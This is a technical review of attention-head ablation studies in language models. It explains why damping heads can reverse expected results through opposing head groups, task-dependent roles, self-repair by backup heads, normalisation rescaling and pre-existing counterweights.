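| 4 writers, 6 cancellers | about +0.16 (estimate) | Reversed result |
| 6 cancellers | +0.29 | Reversed result |

Missing four of the fourteen heads would be enough to make a null result look like a reversal. The study's tables don't include results for random sets of heads, so even the measured +0.29 hasn't passed the second test for a reversed result.

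A plausible selection method can pick many more heads that push one way than the other, and the direction can change with the task. Han-yu Wang also ranked all heads by the absolute effect of mean-ablating them and took the top 20 in each setting. Across the three models, the top 20s for the hierarchical task contained 9 of the 14 cancellers and 1 of the 27 writers. For the modular task, they contained 1 of the 13 cancellers and 16 of the 27 writers. Most heads in each top 20 belonged to neither group, though, so these counts don't show which way damping all 20 would move the readout.

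The near-perfect cancellation is somewhat fragile. On five other random splits of the prompts, removing both groups lowered the readout by 0.05 to 0.07 nats, and one of the five intervals excluded zero. Under mean ablation, the readout dropped by 0.17 nats, and the interval clearly excluded zero.

The simple arithmetic of $P - N$ also fits zero ablation better than mean ablation. The joint effect under zero ablation is within 0.09 nats of the sum of the two separate effects in every setting. Under mean ablation, removing the writers from the 1B model on the hierarchical task changes the readout by −0.44, and removing the cancellers changes it by +0.28. These add up to about −0.17, but removing both groups changes it by −0.34, twice as much. Either the two groups interact or the rest of the model responds differently when both are missing.

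Researchers also can't reliably work out the balance from the scores of individual heads. In the 410M hierarchical setting, the writers' direct effects add up to about 137% of the readout's change between paired prompts, and the cancellers' add up to about 59%. These figures suggest that zeroing the writers should move the readout much more than zeroing the cancellers, but zeroing the cancellers moved it slightly more. One likely reason is that the paired test counts only the part of a head's output that changes with the rule, while zero ablation removes all of it and lets later layers respond.

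Testing the whole set while building it is safer. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) did this with Pythia-410M in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They varied how often two symbols appeared in a prompt and measured the effect on the model's preference between two answer words. They also began with an unsigned shortlist, but added heads one at a time and measured the set's joint effect after each addition. Their score falls if an intervention overshoots.

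Zeroing the resulting sets of 1 to 12 heads removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the effect, compared with 2% to 7% for random sets from the same layers. Adding a head sometimes lowered the score. This is expected if the added head counteracts the effect that the others produce, but overshooting could also cause it.

### Cancellers on one task can support another

Keeping the sign of each head's effect solves the problem only for the task on which the researcher measured it. Han-yu Wang identified the writers and cancellers on one rule task and removed them on the other. The effects of both groups kept their signs in all six comparisons, which isn't surprising because the prompts have the same format and the same two labels.

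When the 410M model had to produce antonyms from four examples, removing the cancellers selected on the hierarchical task lowered the correct antonym's logit by 1.56, so as a group they were supporting the answer. When the task was to name a country's capital, removing the same group raised the correct answer's logit, as it had on the rule tasks. Removing the cancellers selected on the modular task had no clear effect on antonyms, with a shift of +0.03 and an interval that includes zero.

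L11H4's effect also reversed direction. Removing the head lowered the correct antonym's logit by 0.069 (95% interval 0.028 to 0.109) and had almost no effect on capitals. This drop in the antonym logit is less than a twentieth of the group's effect on antonyms, so the other heads, or the combination of heads, must account for most of the group's change of role.

Whether a head is a "canceller" therefore depends on the task, much as whether it is a "suppressor" depends on the readout. A researcher who finds that a set of heads opposes one behaviour can't assume that damping those heads will help on another. But Han-yu Wang changed the readout along with the task, so some of the apparent change of role may come from the readout. The rule tasks compare two labels, while the vocabulary tasks use only the correct answer's logit, which can fall even if its lead over the other answers' logits doesn't.

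### Causal head gating

Han-yu Wang assigned roles by testing heads one by one on short prompts with two possible answers. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) assigned roles to all heads at once, using ordinary datasets and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Each head gets a gate $g$ between 0 and 1, which works like the damping factor $\alpha$ except that an optimiser chooses a separate value for every head. The model's own weights stay frozen, and the optimiser minimises

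$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log P(\text{correct text} \mid \text{prompt}, g) \;-\; \lambda \sum_i \sigma^{-1}(g_i)$$

The first term rewards gates that help the model predict the correct text. The function $\sigma^{-1}$ rises as a gate opens, so the second term gently pushes all gates open if $\lambda$ is positive and closed if $\lambda$ is negative.

This push is there to deal with heads that don't matter. Without it, a gate might end up near 1 because the task needs the head, or simply because nothing moved the gate. Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$. From that starting point they fit them twice more, once with a push toward open ($G^+$) and once with a push toward closed ($G^-$), and compare where each gate ends up:

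| Role | Gate when pushed open ($G^+$) | Gate when pushed closed ($G^-$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ |

A facilitating head's gate stays on even when pushed toward off, and an interfering head's gate stays off even when pushed toward on. An irrelevant head's gate moves in whichever direction it is pushed.

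Nam and colleagues fit the gates with ten random seeds for each of four models on maths, syntax and common-sense questions. To check the scores, they set the gates to $G^+$ and then switched heads fully on and off in order of score. The log-probability of the correct text fell when they switched off facilitating heads, barely changed for irrelevant heads and rose for interfering heads, until they ran out of heads that clearly interfered. This confirms that the scores have the right sign in the gated model. It's weaker evidence about the intact model, where the other heads run at full strength.

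They also compared their scores with causal mediation, which finds heads by copying activations between matched prompts. Heads that mediation linked to function vectors or to symbolic reasoning had much higher facilitation scores than other heads. This supports the facilitating label but provides little evidence about the interfering label.

The roles also varied a lot between runs on the same model and task. Nam and colleagues found that 84% of heads had a facilitation or interference score of at least 0.5 in at least one run. In Llama-3.1-8B, 59.2% of heads interfered with the syntax task in at least one of the ten runs, but none did so in all ten. For any model and task, at most 1.3% of heads interfered in every run.

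Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task, and that the same head can help or interfere depending on which others are active. Damping a set changes which heads are active. So even if a researcher measures the sign of each head's effect separately and damps only the heads that support the behaviour, some of those heads may no longer support it once the others are weaker.

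## Third explanation: other parts of the model compensate

When researchers damp a head, later layers may change their output in a way that makes up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. It usually makes an important head look unimportant, but it can reverse a result only if it adds back more than the damping removed.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found self-repair while checking their work on the Mary-and-John sentences. To make sure they hadn't missed any name movers, they knocked out the three they had found, all at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching on the damaged model showed that other heads were now writing the correct name. Wang and colleagues called the eight with the largest direct effect "backup name movers".

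These heads are already active in the intact model. Four behave much like name movers, two copy both names about equally, and the other two mostly copy the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

Ablating heads one at a time is therefore a poor way to find backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares two rankings of the 141 heads in GPT-2 small that aren't name movers. Ranking heads by their effect in the intact model puts a backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking them by how much their effect grows once the name movers are removed does so 94% of the time.

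Backup heads do only part of the repair. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's direct contribution before and after ablating the name movers. The two suppressors, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39% of the recovery. Unlike the suppressors, the backups attend less to a name when the name movers predict it, so they copy it less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backups copy the right name more and the suppressors suppress it less.

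It is less clear what the backups respond to. McDougall and colleagues removed the name's unembedding direction from the signal reaching the backups, and most of them hardly changed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began copying the name. Perhaps both kinds of head respond to the same cue that a name needs copying, and the name movers normally remove it because they come first.

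### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small could compensate for missing heads because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the logit of its top answer.

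For each layer, they compared the direct effect on that logit with the total effect of ablating the layer. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, although they had expected it to be at least as large because ablation also removes an input to later layers. The two measures correlated poorly except late in the network.

McGrath and colleagues then checked how each later layer's direct effect changed after an ablation. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace lost ones.

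Late MLP layers also compensated. In the intact model they often lower the logit of the top answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and after the ablation they lowered it less. Most of the response to ablating early layers came from attention, but almost all of the response to ablating layer 23 came from MLPs.

At layer 23, the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed to compensate. Compensation was strongest at middle layers, but even there it restored only about 70% of the lost logit. A regression of the compensation on the direct effect had a slope below 1 for every ablated layer past layer 13. On average, these ablations still lowered the answer's logit.

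### When compensation reverses a result

Suppose a head contributes $d$ logits directly and later parts of the model restore a fraction $f$ of whatever it loses. Removing the head changes the readout by

$$\Delta D = -(1-f)\,d$$

When $d = 1$, the readout falls by 0.3 logits if $f = 0.7$ and rises by 0.3 logits if $f = 1.3$. Damping the head to strength $\alpha$ multiplies the change by $1-\alpha$ if $f$ stays the same.

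Ordinary self-repair, with $f$ between 0 and 1, can therefore reduce a large predicted drop to a small one or to what looks like a null result. It can't turn the drop into a rise, which for a single head happens only with overcorrection.

Overcorrection on some prompts isn't enough to reverse the result either, because most experiments average over prompts. Suppose a head contributes 1 logit on each of three prompts, and the model restores 20%, 50% and 140% of it. The readout changes by −0.8, −0.5 and +0.4, so the average change is −0.3 even though the third prompt shows a reversal.

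### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda asked whether self-repair also occurs outside narrow tasks. They resample-ablated individual heads in several Pythia and GPT-2 models and in Llama-7B while the models read ordinary text. For Pythia-1B this meant a million tokens from its own training data. They recorded the logit of the correct next token and computed

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

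For a head that supports the correct token, a positive value means the rest of the model made up for some of the loss.

Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. On average the repair was incomplete, and removing the head still lowered the correct token's logit slightly. They also observe informally that some basic heads, such as the induction heads that continue repeated sequences, don't seem to get repaired.

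The researchers plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of these heads looked repaired on average, but the amount of repair varied widely between tokens. Another head, L20H14, had substantial direct effects that showed no clear relation to the effects of removing it.

On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda don't give a rate for this, but they warn that self-repair may overcompensate on some narrow sets of prompts. Researchers usually damp heads on narrow sets like these.

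### Rescaling by the normalisation step

Part of the measured repair comes from normalisation rather than from heads or MLP layers. The normalisation factor $\sigma$ grows with the length of the final residual stream vector. Removing a head usually shortens that vector, so the model divides by a smaller factor, $\sigma'$, and every remaining contribution gets larger.

If nothing else responds, the new readout is

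$$D' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}(D - d)$$

For a positive readout, this is larger than $D$ whenever

$$\frac{d}{D} < 1 - \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}$$

Removing a head raises the readout if the head's share of the readout is smaller than the proportion by which its removal shrinks $\sigma$. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a head in the last layer can shorten the stream by around 5%. At 5%, removing any head that contributes less than 0.5 logits to a readout of 10 logits would raise the readout. For the Mary-and-John average of 3.56 logits, the threshold would be about 0.18.

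Rushing and Nanda found such reversals in Pythia-160M, where zeroing a last-layer head could raise the correct token's logit even when the head's direct effect was positive. Only the normalisation step comes after that head. It rescales all the logits by the same factor, so it can widen an answer's lead but can't change which answer leads. A rise in the logit difference that leaves accuracy unchanged fits this mechanism.

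The choice of ablation matters too. Resample ablation of another last-layer head in the same model shrank $\sigma$ on 90.66% of the tokens where that head's direct effect was largest. Mean ablation shrank it on 98.75% of those tokens, and zero ablation on 100%.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across models, rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they offer this only as a rough indication. The restored share takes extreme values on some tokens, so they limited it to between 0 and 100% for each token before averaging. The average could mean that rescaling restores about a third of the effect on a typical token, or all of the effect on 30% of tokens and none on the rest.

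### Erasure neurons

MLP layers contribute to self-repair mostly by suppressing the correct token less. Rushing and Nanda traced this to individual neurons in the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M by ablating a head just before it. The neuron that contributed most to the repair usually had a negative direct effect on the correct token in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation.

A few neurons can provide much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the layer, restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But different neurons compensate on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also shifted slightly, some in each direction, and their changes largely cancelled.

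Overcorrection is harder when a later component compensates by erasing less, because it can restore only what it was removing. Suppose a head contributes 1 logit and a later neuron responds by removing 0.7. Without the head, the neuron removes nothing, so the readout falls by 0.3. The readout would rise only if the neuron normally removed more than the head contributes, say 1.3 logits. But then the head's net effect in the intact model would already be −0.3, despite its positive direct contribution. A component can exceed this limit if it switches from opposing the answer to supporting it, as L10H7 did when Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers.

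Erasure also happens without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's output on ordinary text in five of seven model families. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) also treats compensation as already present in the intact model.

### Average overcorrection in small models

The clearest evidence of overcorrection on average comes from research on compression, which makes a model smaller by lowering its numerical precision or removing parts. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied why compression harms some models more than others. They tested six Pythia models on sentences like the Mary-and-John example. The models had 410 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same data in the same order.

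In each model they found the heads that retrieve the right name and ranked them by direct contribution. They then zeroed heads in that order until they had removed roughly 0.8 logits. When zeroing whole heads didn't get close enough to that target, they damped the last one partway. They fixed these choices on 1,000 prompts and measured the results on 2,000 new ones.

Their accounting splits the change in the readout into the contribution they removed and four responses: from the two strongest copy suppressors, from all other heads, from MLP layers and from normalisation. All values are averages in logits:

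| Model | Removed | Suppressors | Other heads | MLPs | Normalisation | Change in readout | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | −0.797 | +0.583 | +0.171 | −0.010 | +0.120 | +0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | −0.795 | −0.045 | +1.106 | −0.085 | +0.045 | +0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | −0.756 | +0.003 | +0.754 | −0.002 | +0.028 | +0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | −0.888 | +0.167 | +0.093 | +0.087 | +0.065 | −0.476 | 46% |
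| 6.9B | −0.829 | +0.106 | +0.068 | +0.085 | +0.009 | −0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | −0.851 | +0.076 | +0.071 | +0.073 | +0.049 | −0.581 | 32% |

In the three smaller models, the readout rose on average after the researchers removed heads that directly support the right answer. In the three larger models, it fell, and the models restored less than half of the loss.

The rises are small compared with logit differences of 4 to 5 in the intact models. At 410M and 1.4B, the normalisation term is at least as large as the rise, so the heads and MLP layers alone restored about 93% and 100% of the loss. Only the 1B model would clearly have overcorrected without rescaling. The tables include neither intervals for these average changes nor a comparison with removing random heads. By the two tests for a reversed result, the 1B model is a good candidate and the other two are weak ones.

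### Preventing the backup response

Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the responding heads preserve the answer. In each model, they picked the smallest set of backup heads that accounted for 90% of the positive response on the first 1,000 prompts. They repeated the ablation on the new prompts while fixing these heads' outputs, at the position where the model answers, to their values in the intact model. All later components could still respond. In a further condition, they also held the two suppressors fixed.

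| Model | Backups held | Change with natural response | Change with backups held | Change with backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 9 | +0.067 | −0.078 | −0.728 |
| 1B | 1 | +0.226 | +0.125 | −0.815 |
| 1.4B | 14 | +0.027 | −0.354 | −0.464 |
| 2.8B | 19 | −0.476 | −1.316 | −1.770 |
| 6.9B | 32 | −0.561 | −0.675 | −0.905 |
| 12B | 34 | −0.581 | −0.878 | −1.018 |

Holding the backups fixed made the ablation more harmful in every model, by between 0.101 logits at 1B (95% interval 0.029 to 0.185) and 0.840 logits at 2.8B (0.768 to 0.905). Holding the suppressors fixed as well eliminated all three reversals. At 410M and 1B, the readout then fell by about as much as the ablation had removed, which is strong evidence that compensation caused the rise in those models.

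In the 1B model, a single backup head accounted for at least 90% of the positive response, yet holding it fixed lowered the readout by only 0.101 logits. Something else must have compensated for most of the loss, probably the suppressors, since holding them fixed as well lowered the readout by almost another logit. The suppressors presumably had less to push down when the backup head couldn't restore the right name.

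In the larger models, the drop with both groups held was bigger than the contribution the researchers had removed. At 2.8B, the drop was 1.770 logits and the removed contribution was 0.888. Holding a head at its old output also affects the layers after it, so the extra harm doesn't measure only how much that head restores. The 1.4B result also calls for some caution, because holding the backups changed the amount removed by 0.049 logits.

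Gupta and colleagues also cut the signal from the retrieval heads to selected backups while leaving it intact for the rest of the model. The backups' contributions hardly changed, or fell slightly. The backups seem to respond to a wider change in the model's state, much as McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

### Why larger models restore less

Smaller Pythia models have more suppression to release. In the intact 410M model, the copy suppressors lower the logit difference by about 1.1 logits, roughly a quarter of its value. In the intact 12B model, they lower it by only 0.2 logits, about 5%.

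Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot and then correct themselves. When they read out a prediction after every layer, the right name's lead over the wrong one peaked before the final layer in the four smaller models and at the final layer in the two largest. But when they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead, its lead peaked at the final layer in every model.

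The other heads' net response also shrinks as models get larger. It offset about 80% of the loss that remained after the suppressors weakened at 410M, but only about 9% at 12B. Yet holding the backups fixed at 12B caused a loss of 0.297 logits, far more than the heads' net response of 0.071. The responding heads may have opposing effects that partly cancel in the sum. Gupta and colleagues leave that question open.

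### How much overcorrection can explain

Even in a small model, overcorrection depends on how much the researcher removes. On the first 1,000 prompts, Gupta and colleagues estimated that removing 0.5 logits from the 410M model would raise the readout by about 0.05. Removing ten heads caused a much larger loss, and the model restored only about 80% of it. By the tenth head, the suppressors had almost no suppression left to withdraw. A researcher who damps a few heads gently could therefore see a reversal that disappears with a stronger ablation.

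How much the model compensates also depends on the kind of damage. Storing the retrieval heads' weights at 4-bit precision leaves the heads running but makes them less accurate. The researchers did this to enough heads in the 410M model to bring the direct loss close to 0.5 logits, and 55% of that loss reached the output. The model therefore made up for less than half of the loss, whereas it had overcorrected when heads were zeroed.

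Average overcorrection happens, but the measured cases come from one family of models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, on a task where the right answer is a copied name, the kind of answer copy suppressors act on. In the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and for single heads on ordinary text, average repair was incomplete. A researcher who attributes a reversal in a larger model to overcorrection therefore needs to measure the later response directly. One of Sadasivan's models, Qwen3.5-0.8B, is within the size range where the readout rose, but hedging in an answer about cooking is a very different behaviour from copying a name.

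Compensation can also contribute to a reversal without overcorrecting for any single head, if some of the damped heads raise the readout and others lower it. Suppose the supporting heads contribute 2.0 logits and the opposing heads −1.5. Damping them all to half strength should lower the readout by 0.25. Now suppose later layers restore 70% of what the supporting heads lose, but offset only 20% of the change in the opposing heads. The loss from the supporting heads shrinks from 1.0 to 0.3 logits, while the gain from weakening the opposing heads shrinks only from 0.75 to 0.6, so the readout rises by 0.3. These numbers are invented, but Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of repair differs widely from head to head, so there is no reason to expect it to be equal for the two groups.

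## Does compensation begin with the damage, or exist before it?

Names like "backup head" and "Hydra effect" suggest that later components stay inactive until an earlier one fails. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue instead that the later components oppose the earlier one all along, and that ablating it only releases that opposition.

The answer affects how to read a reversed result. If compensation begins with the damage, a reversal is evidence only about the damaged model, and the head may still support the behaviour in normal use. If the opposition existed before the damage, the reversal is also evidence about the intact model.

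A single ablation can't settle this because it shows only the two end points. Suppose a later head contributes −0.2 logits in the intact model and +0.3 after an earlier head is ablated. Its contribution may have risen steadily as the earlier head weakened, or it may have stayed at −0.2 until some threshold and then jumped. To distinguish these cases, Ahmad and colleagues changed the earlier component gradually.

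### The true-or-false task

The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one worded the same except for the fact it asserted. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs it judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. The readout was the average logit of the right verdict words ("true", "True" and so on) minus the average logit of the wrong ones.

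In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, had a very large effect on the verdict. When they replaced the core's activation with its activation on the partner statement, the readout fell by between 52.7% and 56.6%. This swap removes the right signal and adds the wrong one, so removing the signal alone would probably lower the readout less.

They then looked for later "directions" that might respond. A direction is a single MLP neuron or a small part of a head or MLP layer, with a fixed output vector. Using the weights alone, they selected directions whose output strongly promotes or suppresses words such as "true", "false" or "fake". This left 81 directions that come after a core neuron and can therefore receive its output.

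### Measuring an intervention as a dose

To compare interventions, Ahmad and colleagues put them all on one scale. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner statement. The midpoint of the pair is $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a' - a$. If the researcher forces the activation to a value $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

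For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Then $m = 3$ and $\Delta = -4$, and the true statement gets these doses:

| Imposed activation | Dose | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1 | Leaves the neuron as it was |
| 3 | 0 | Removes the difference between true and false |
| 1 | −1 | Gives the neuron its activation on the false statement |
| 0 | −1.5 | Pushes it even further toward "false" |

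The last row is an ordinary zero ablation. Here it does more than remove the neuron's signal, because zero lies beyond the value the neuron takes on false statements. Every ablation that replaces an activation has a dose like this, but the researcher usually doesn't choose it or know what it is.

The next step is to measure what a later direction contributes at each dose. Ahmad and colleagues did this with one intervention nested inside another:

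1. They ran the statement with the core set to the chosen dose and recorded the readout.
2. They ran the partner statement with its own core at the same dose and recorded the later direction's activation.
3. They ran the first statement again at the same dose, but gave the later direction the activation from step 2.

The fall in the readout between steps 1 and 3 is the direction's contribution, $E(\lambda)$. It is positive when the direction supports the right verdict and negative when the direction opposes it. The core has the same dose in both runs, so its contribution cancels out.

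### Counterweights and relays

If a later direction responds in proportion to the core's signal, its contribution should follow a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The intercept, "own", is what the direction contributes when the core doesn't distinguish true from false. The slope, $\gamma$, shows how the direction responds to the core. If $\gamma$ is positive, the direction passes on the core's signal, and its contribution falls as that signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a direction a relay. If $\gamma$ is negative, the direction is a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens.

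A neuron in layer 31 of Mistral has an intercept of about −0.39 and a slope of about −0.40. On that line, it contributes −0.79 logits to the right verdict in the intact model and −0.39 at a dose of 0. Removing the core's signal therefore adds about 0.4 logits to the right verdict, although the neuron's contribution is still negative.

A counterweight opposes the core but may still raise the readout overall, so it differs from a suppressor. According to its fitted line, one direction in Mistral's layer 22 adds about 0.22 logits to the right verdict in the intact model. It is a counterweight because it would add more, about 0.30, without the core's signal.

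This distinction also explains how a component can seem to switch on even though it has been responding all along. A head with an intercept of 0.1 and a slope of −0.1 contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.1 logits once the signal is gone. The backup heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, whose importance became clear only after the name movers were removed, could be counterweights of this kind.

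### What the tests found

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the doses +1, 0 and −1. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero after correcting for multiple tests. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That ratio may not hold for other components, since the researchers selected these by the words they affect.

They then tested doses of +½ and −½, which they hadn't used for the fit. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at these doses (out-of-sample $R^2$), depending on the model. The typical error was 9% of a direction's full range.

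The slopes were also related to the models' weights. For each direction, the researchers measured how closely the vector the core writes matches the weights the direction uses to read the residual stream. Directions with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The match didn't predict whether the slope was positive or negative, and it correlated with the direction's contribution in the intact model about as strongly as with the slope.

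This result shows that the connection exists before anyone intervenes, but that is true on both views, because a component that switches on when the core fails also needs a way to read the core's output. The correlation is therefore better evidence that the slopes reflect real connections than that the response is always active.

The same responses appeared in the base versions of the four models, so instruction tuning didn't create them. They were fairly small, though, and nothing in this experiment came close to a reversed result. In the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the counterweights that the researchers compared with the base models restored only 6% to 11% of the margin that the intervention removed.

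### The same test on GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues also returned to the Mary-and-John task, where earlier researchers had identified the relevant heads. They used two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, as the core, and paired each sentence with a copy that had the two names swapped. Ten of the known heads are in later layers, where this intervention can affect them.

Seven of the ten heads followed the linear law, and all seven were counterweights. L10H7, the copy suppressor, had the steepest slope at −0.886, followed by a backup name mover at −0.127. Five of the seven backup heads in these layers had a reliable slope, and the other two barely responded.

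The remaining head, L11H10, is the other negative name mover. Its response curved, apparently because most of the name movers' signal reaches it through L10H7. When the researchers added L10H7 to the core, so that they controlled it too, L11H10's response became almost straight and its slope nearly quadrupled.

The evidence is strong that copy suppressors oppose the name movers even before any damage. McDougall and colleagues had already shown that L10H7 pushes down the predicted name in the intact model, and in the dose experiment this push weakens roughly in step with the name movers' signal. The evidence on backup heads is weaker because the swap makes the name movers write a different name instead of silencing them. A backup that responds only when they write no name at all might hardly react.

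### What a straight line can exclude

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the shape of the response shows whether compensation begins with the damage or exists before it. If a component switches on in response to damage, its response should stay level and then rise as the dose increases. If it was already opposing the damped component, its response should be linear. This is a sensible test, but five doses are too few to distinguish the two shapes clearly.

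Consider an invented component that contributes nothing until the core's signal is completely gone, then responds in proportion to the wrong signal. Here is its contribution, along with the line that best fits the doses +1, 0 and −1:

| Dose | +1 | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fitted line | −0.17 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

At the two doses left out of the fit, the line is off by only 8% of the component's range, and its out-of-sample $R^2$ is 0.89. Both figures are about as good as the study's, so a component with a clear threshold could pass the held-out test.

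The fit at the original three doses is more informative. There, the line explains 75% of the variation in the invented component, compared with 94% to 98% for the study's four featured directions, one from each model. Those four probably respond before the core's signal is gone. But the researchers chose them from among the best fits, so these four don't show that the other directions respond the same way.

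Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments predicted the held-out doses better than the fitted lines did, with about a quarter of the weighted squared error. They conclude that the response is smooth and roughly linear, and that the test doesn't favour a line over other smooth curves. They also report that adding a curved term to the fit barely changes $\gamma$. This is weak support, because the doses are symmetric around zero, so a squared term has almost no effect on the slope.

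A line inside the normal range also can't exclude a switch outside it. The researchers tested doses of −3, −5 and −7, which push the core well past its value on the partner statement. Only 10 of the 68 directions stayed on their lines beyond −1. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the departures to saturation, meaning that the response levels off. This fits a neuron in Gemma's layer 38, but not one in Mistral's layer 31 (a different neuron from the earlier example). The values are in logits, averaged over true and false statements:

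| Dose | Gemma neuron, measured | Gemma neuron, line | Mistral neuron, measured | Mistral neuron, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1.07 | −0.85 | −2.01 | −2.06 |
| −1 | +0.54 | +0.46 | −1.55 | −1.64 |
| −3 | +1.63 | +1.76 | +0.22 | −1.23 |
| −5 | +1.88 | +3.07 | +0.76 | −0.81 |
| −7 | +1.97 | +4.38 | +0.55 | −0.39 |

The Mistral neuron's contribution hardly changes inside the normal range. Between doses of −1 and −3 it rises by almost 1.8 logits, more than four times what the line predicts. That looks more like a threshold than a fixed slope, but other parts of the model could be responsible, since the model's verdict has flipped by −3 and many other components have probably changed too.

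Ordinary ablations often produce doses outside the normal range. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for mean ablation in GPT-2 small and found that the typical dose was close to 0 for both name movers, but doses varied a lot between prompts. The dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of pairs for L9H6 and 8% for L9H9. Some of the compensation in earlier experiments may therefore have happened at doses where the linear law fails.

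The dose scale would also miss a component that switches on when the core falls silent, because the scale measures how well the core distinguishes a statement from its partner, not how active the core is. At the midpoint of 3 in the earlier example, the neuron carries no information about truth but is still firing, so such a component would not respond. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not rule out a component that has almost no coupling in the intact model but activates under ablation. They also studied only one verdict task in the larger models, at a single token position, and leave open whether the law holds when a model writes a longer answer.

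### Why rescaling seems to matter less here

Ahmad and colleagues found that the final normalisation step explains at most 4.5% of the response they checked. Rushing and Nanda had estimated that rescaling restores around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect. Both results can be right because the two studies measured different quantities after different interventions.

Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, but a swap replaces one vector with another, so the stream may not get shorter. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, strong doses made it longer, which shrank the remaining contributions by up to 11%. Ahmad and colleagues say their check doesn't apply to ablations that delete a component.

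The percentages also have different denominators. Suppose a head contributes 0.25 logits to a readout of 4, and removing it makes normalisation enlarge everything else by 2%. The readout regains about 0.08 logits, or roughly 30% of the loss. The same 2% moves a later neuron's contribution only from −0.5 to −0.51 logits. If that contribution instead rose by 0.3 logits, rescaling would explain none of the rise, because it makes the contribution more negative.

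The 4.5% figure comes from one prominent counterweight in each of three models, with 50 pairs of statements per model. It is good evidence that rescaling didn't create those counterweights, but rescaling may still matter when a researcher zeroes a whole head.

### Evidence from retrieval heads

The linear law seems to have no published replications or direct replies so far, but the retrieval-head ablations by Gupta and colleagues provide independent evidence. If the copy suppressors only stop suppressing, the amount of suppression in the intact model limits how much opposition an ablation can remove.

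In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter relative of GPT-2 small, the suppressors normally lower the logit difference by 0.41 logits. Removing the ten strongest retrieval heads reduced this suppression by 0.32 logits. The model restored 0.97 logits in total, so even ending the suppression completely would have accounted for less than half of the repair. Other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51 logits, and normalisation accounts for most of the rest.

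In Meta's OPT-6.7B, the suppressors did not weaken on average when the loss was 0.5 logits. If anything, they suppressed the right name slightly more. Yet the model still recovered a substantial part of what it lost when Gupta and colleagues removed retrieval heads.

The suppressors and the backup heads also responded to different things. Cutting only the direct signal from the retrieval heads hardly affected the Pythia backups, but it made the suppressors push less against the right name, as expected if they respond directly to that signal.

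This doesn't prove that the backup heads switch on, because they could have a standing connection to the retrieval heads through other components. In Pythia-410M, their combined response grew as the researchers removed more heads, which fits a gradual response. But each step removed a different head, so the result doesn't cleanly show how the response depends on the amount of damage. Release of standing opposition explains part of the compensation well, and either view could still explain the rest.

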